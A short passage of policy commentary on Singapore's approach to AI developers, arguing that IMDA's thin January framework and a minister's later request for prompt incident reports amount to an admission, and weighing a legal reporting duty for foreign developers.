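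The case for calling it an admission is already fairly strong on the duties of developers. IMDA's January framework contained almost no guidance for them, and by October a senior minister was asking them in person to report incidents immediately. Singapore could make such reporting a legal duty, perhaps for any developer whose models its banks or public agencies use. It would then have to enforce that duty against foreign companies that, as Shanmugam said, it depends on.
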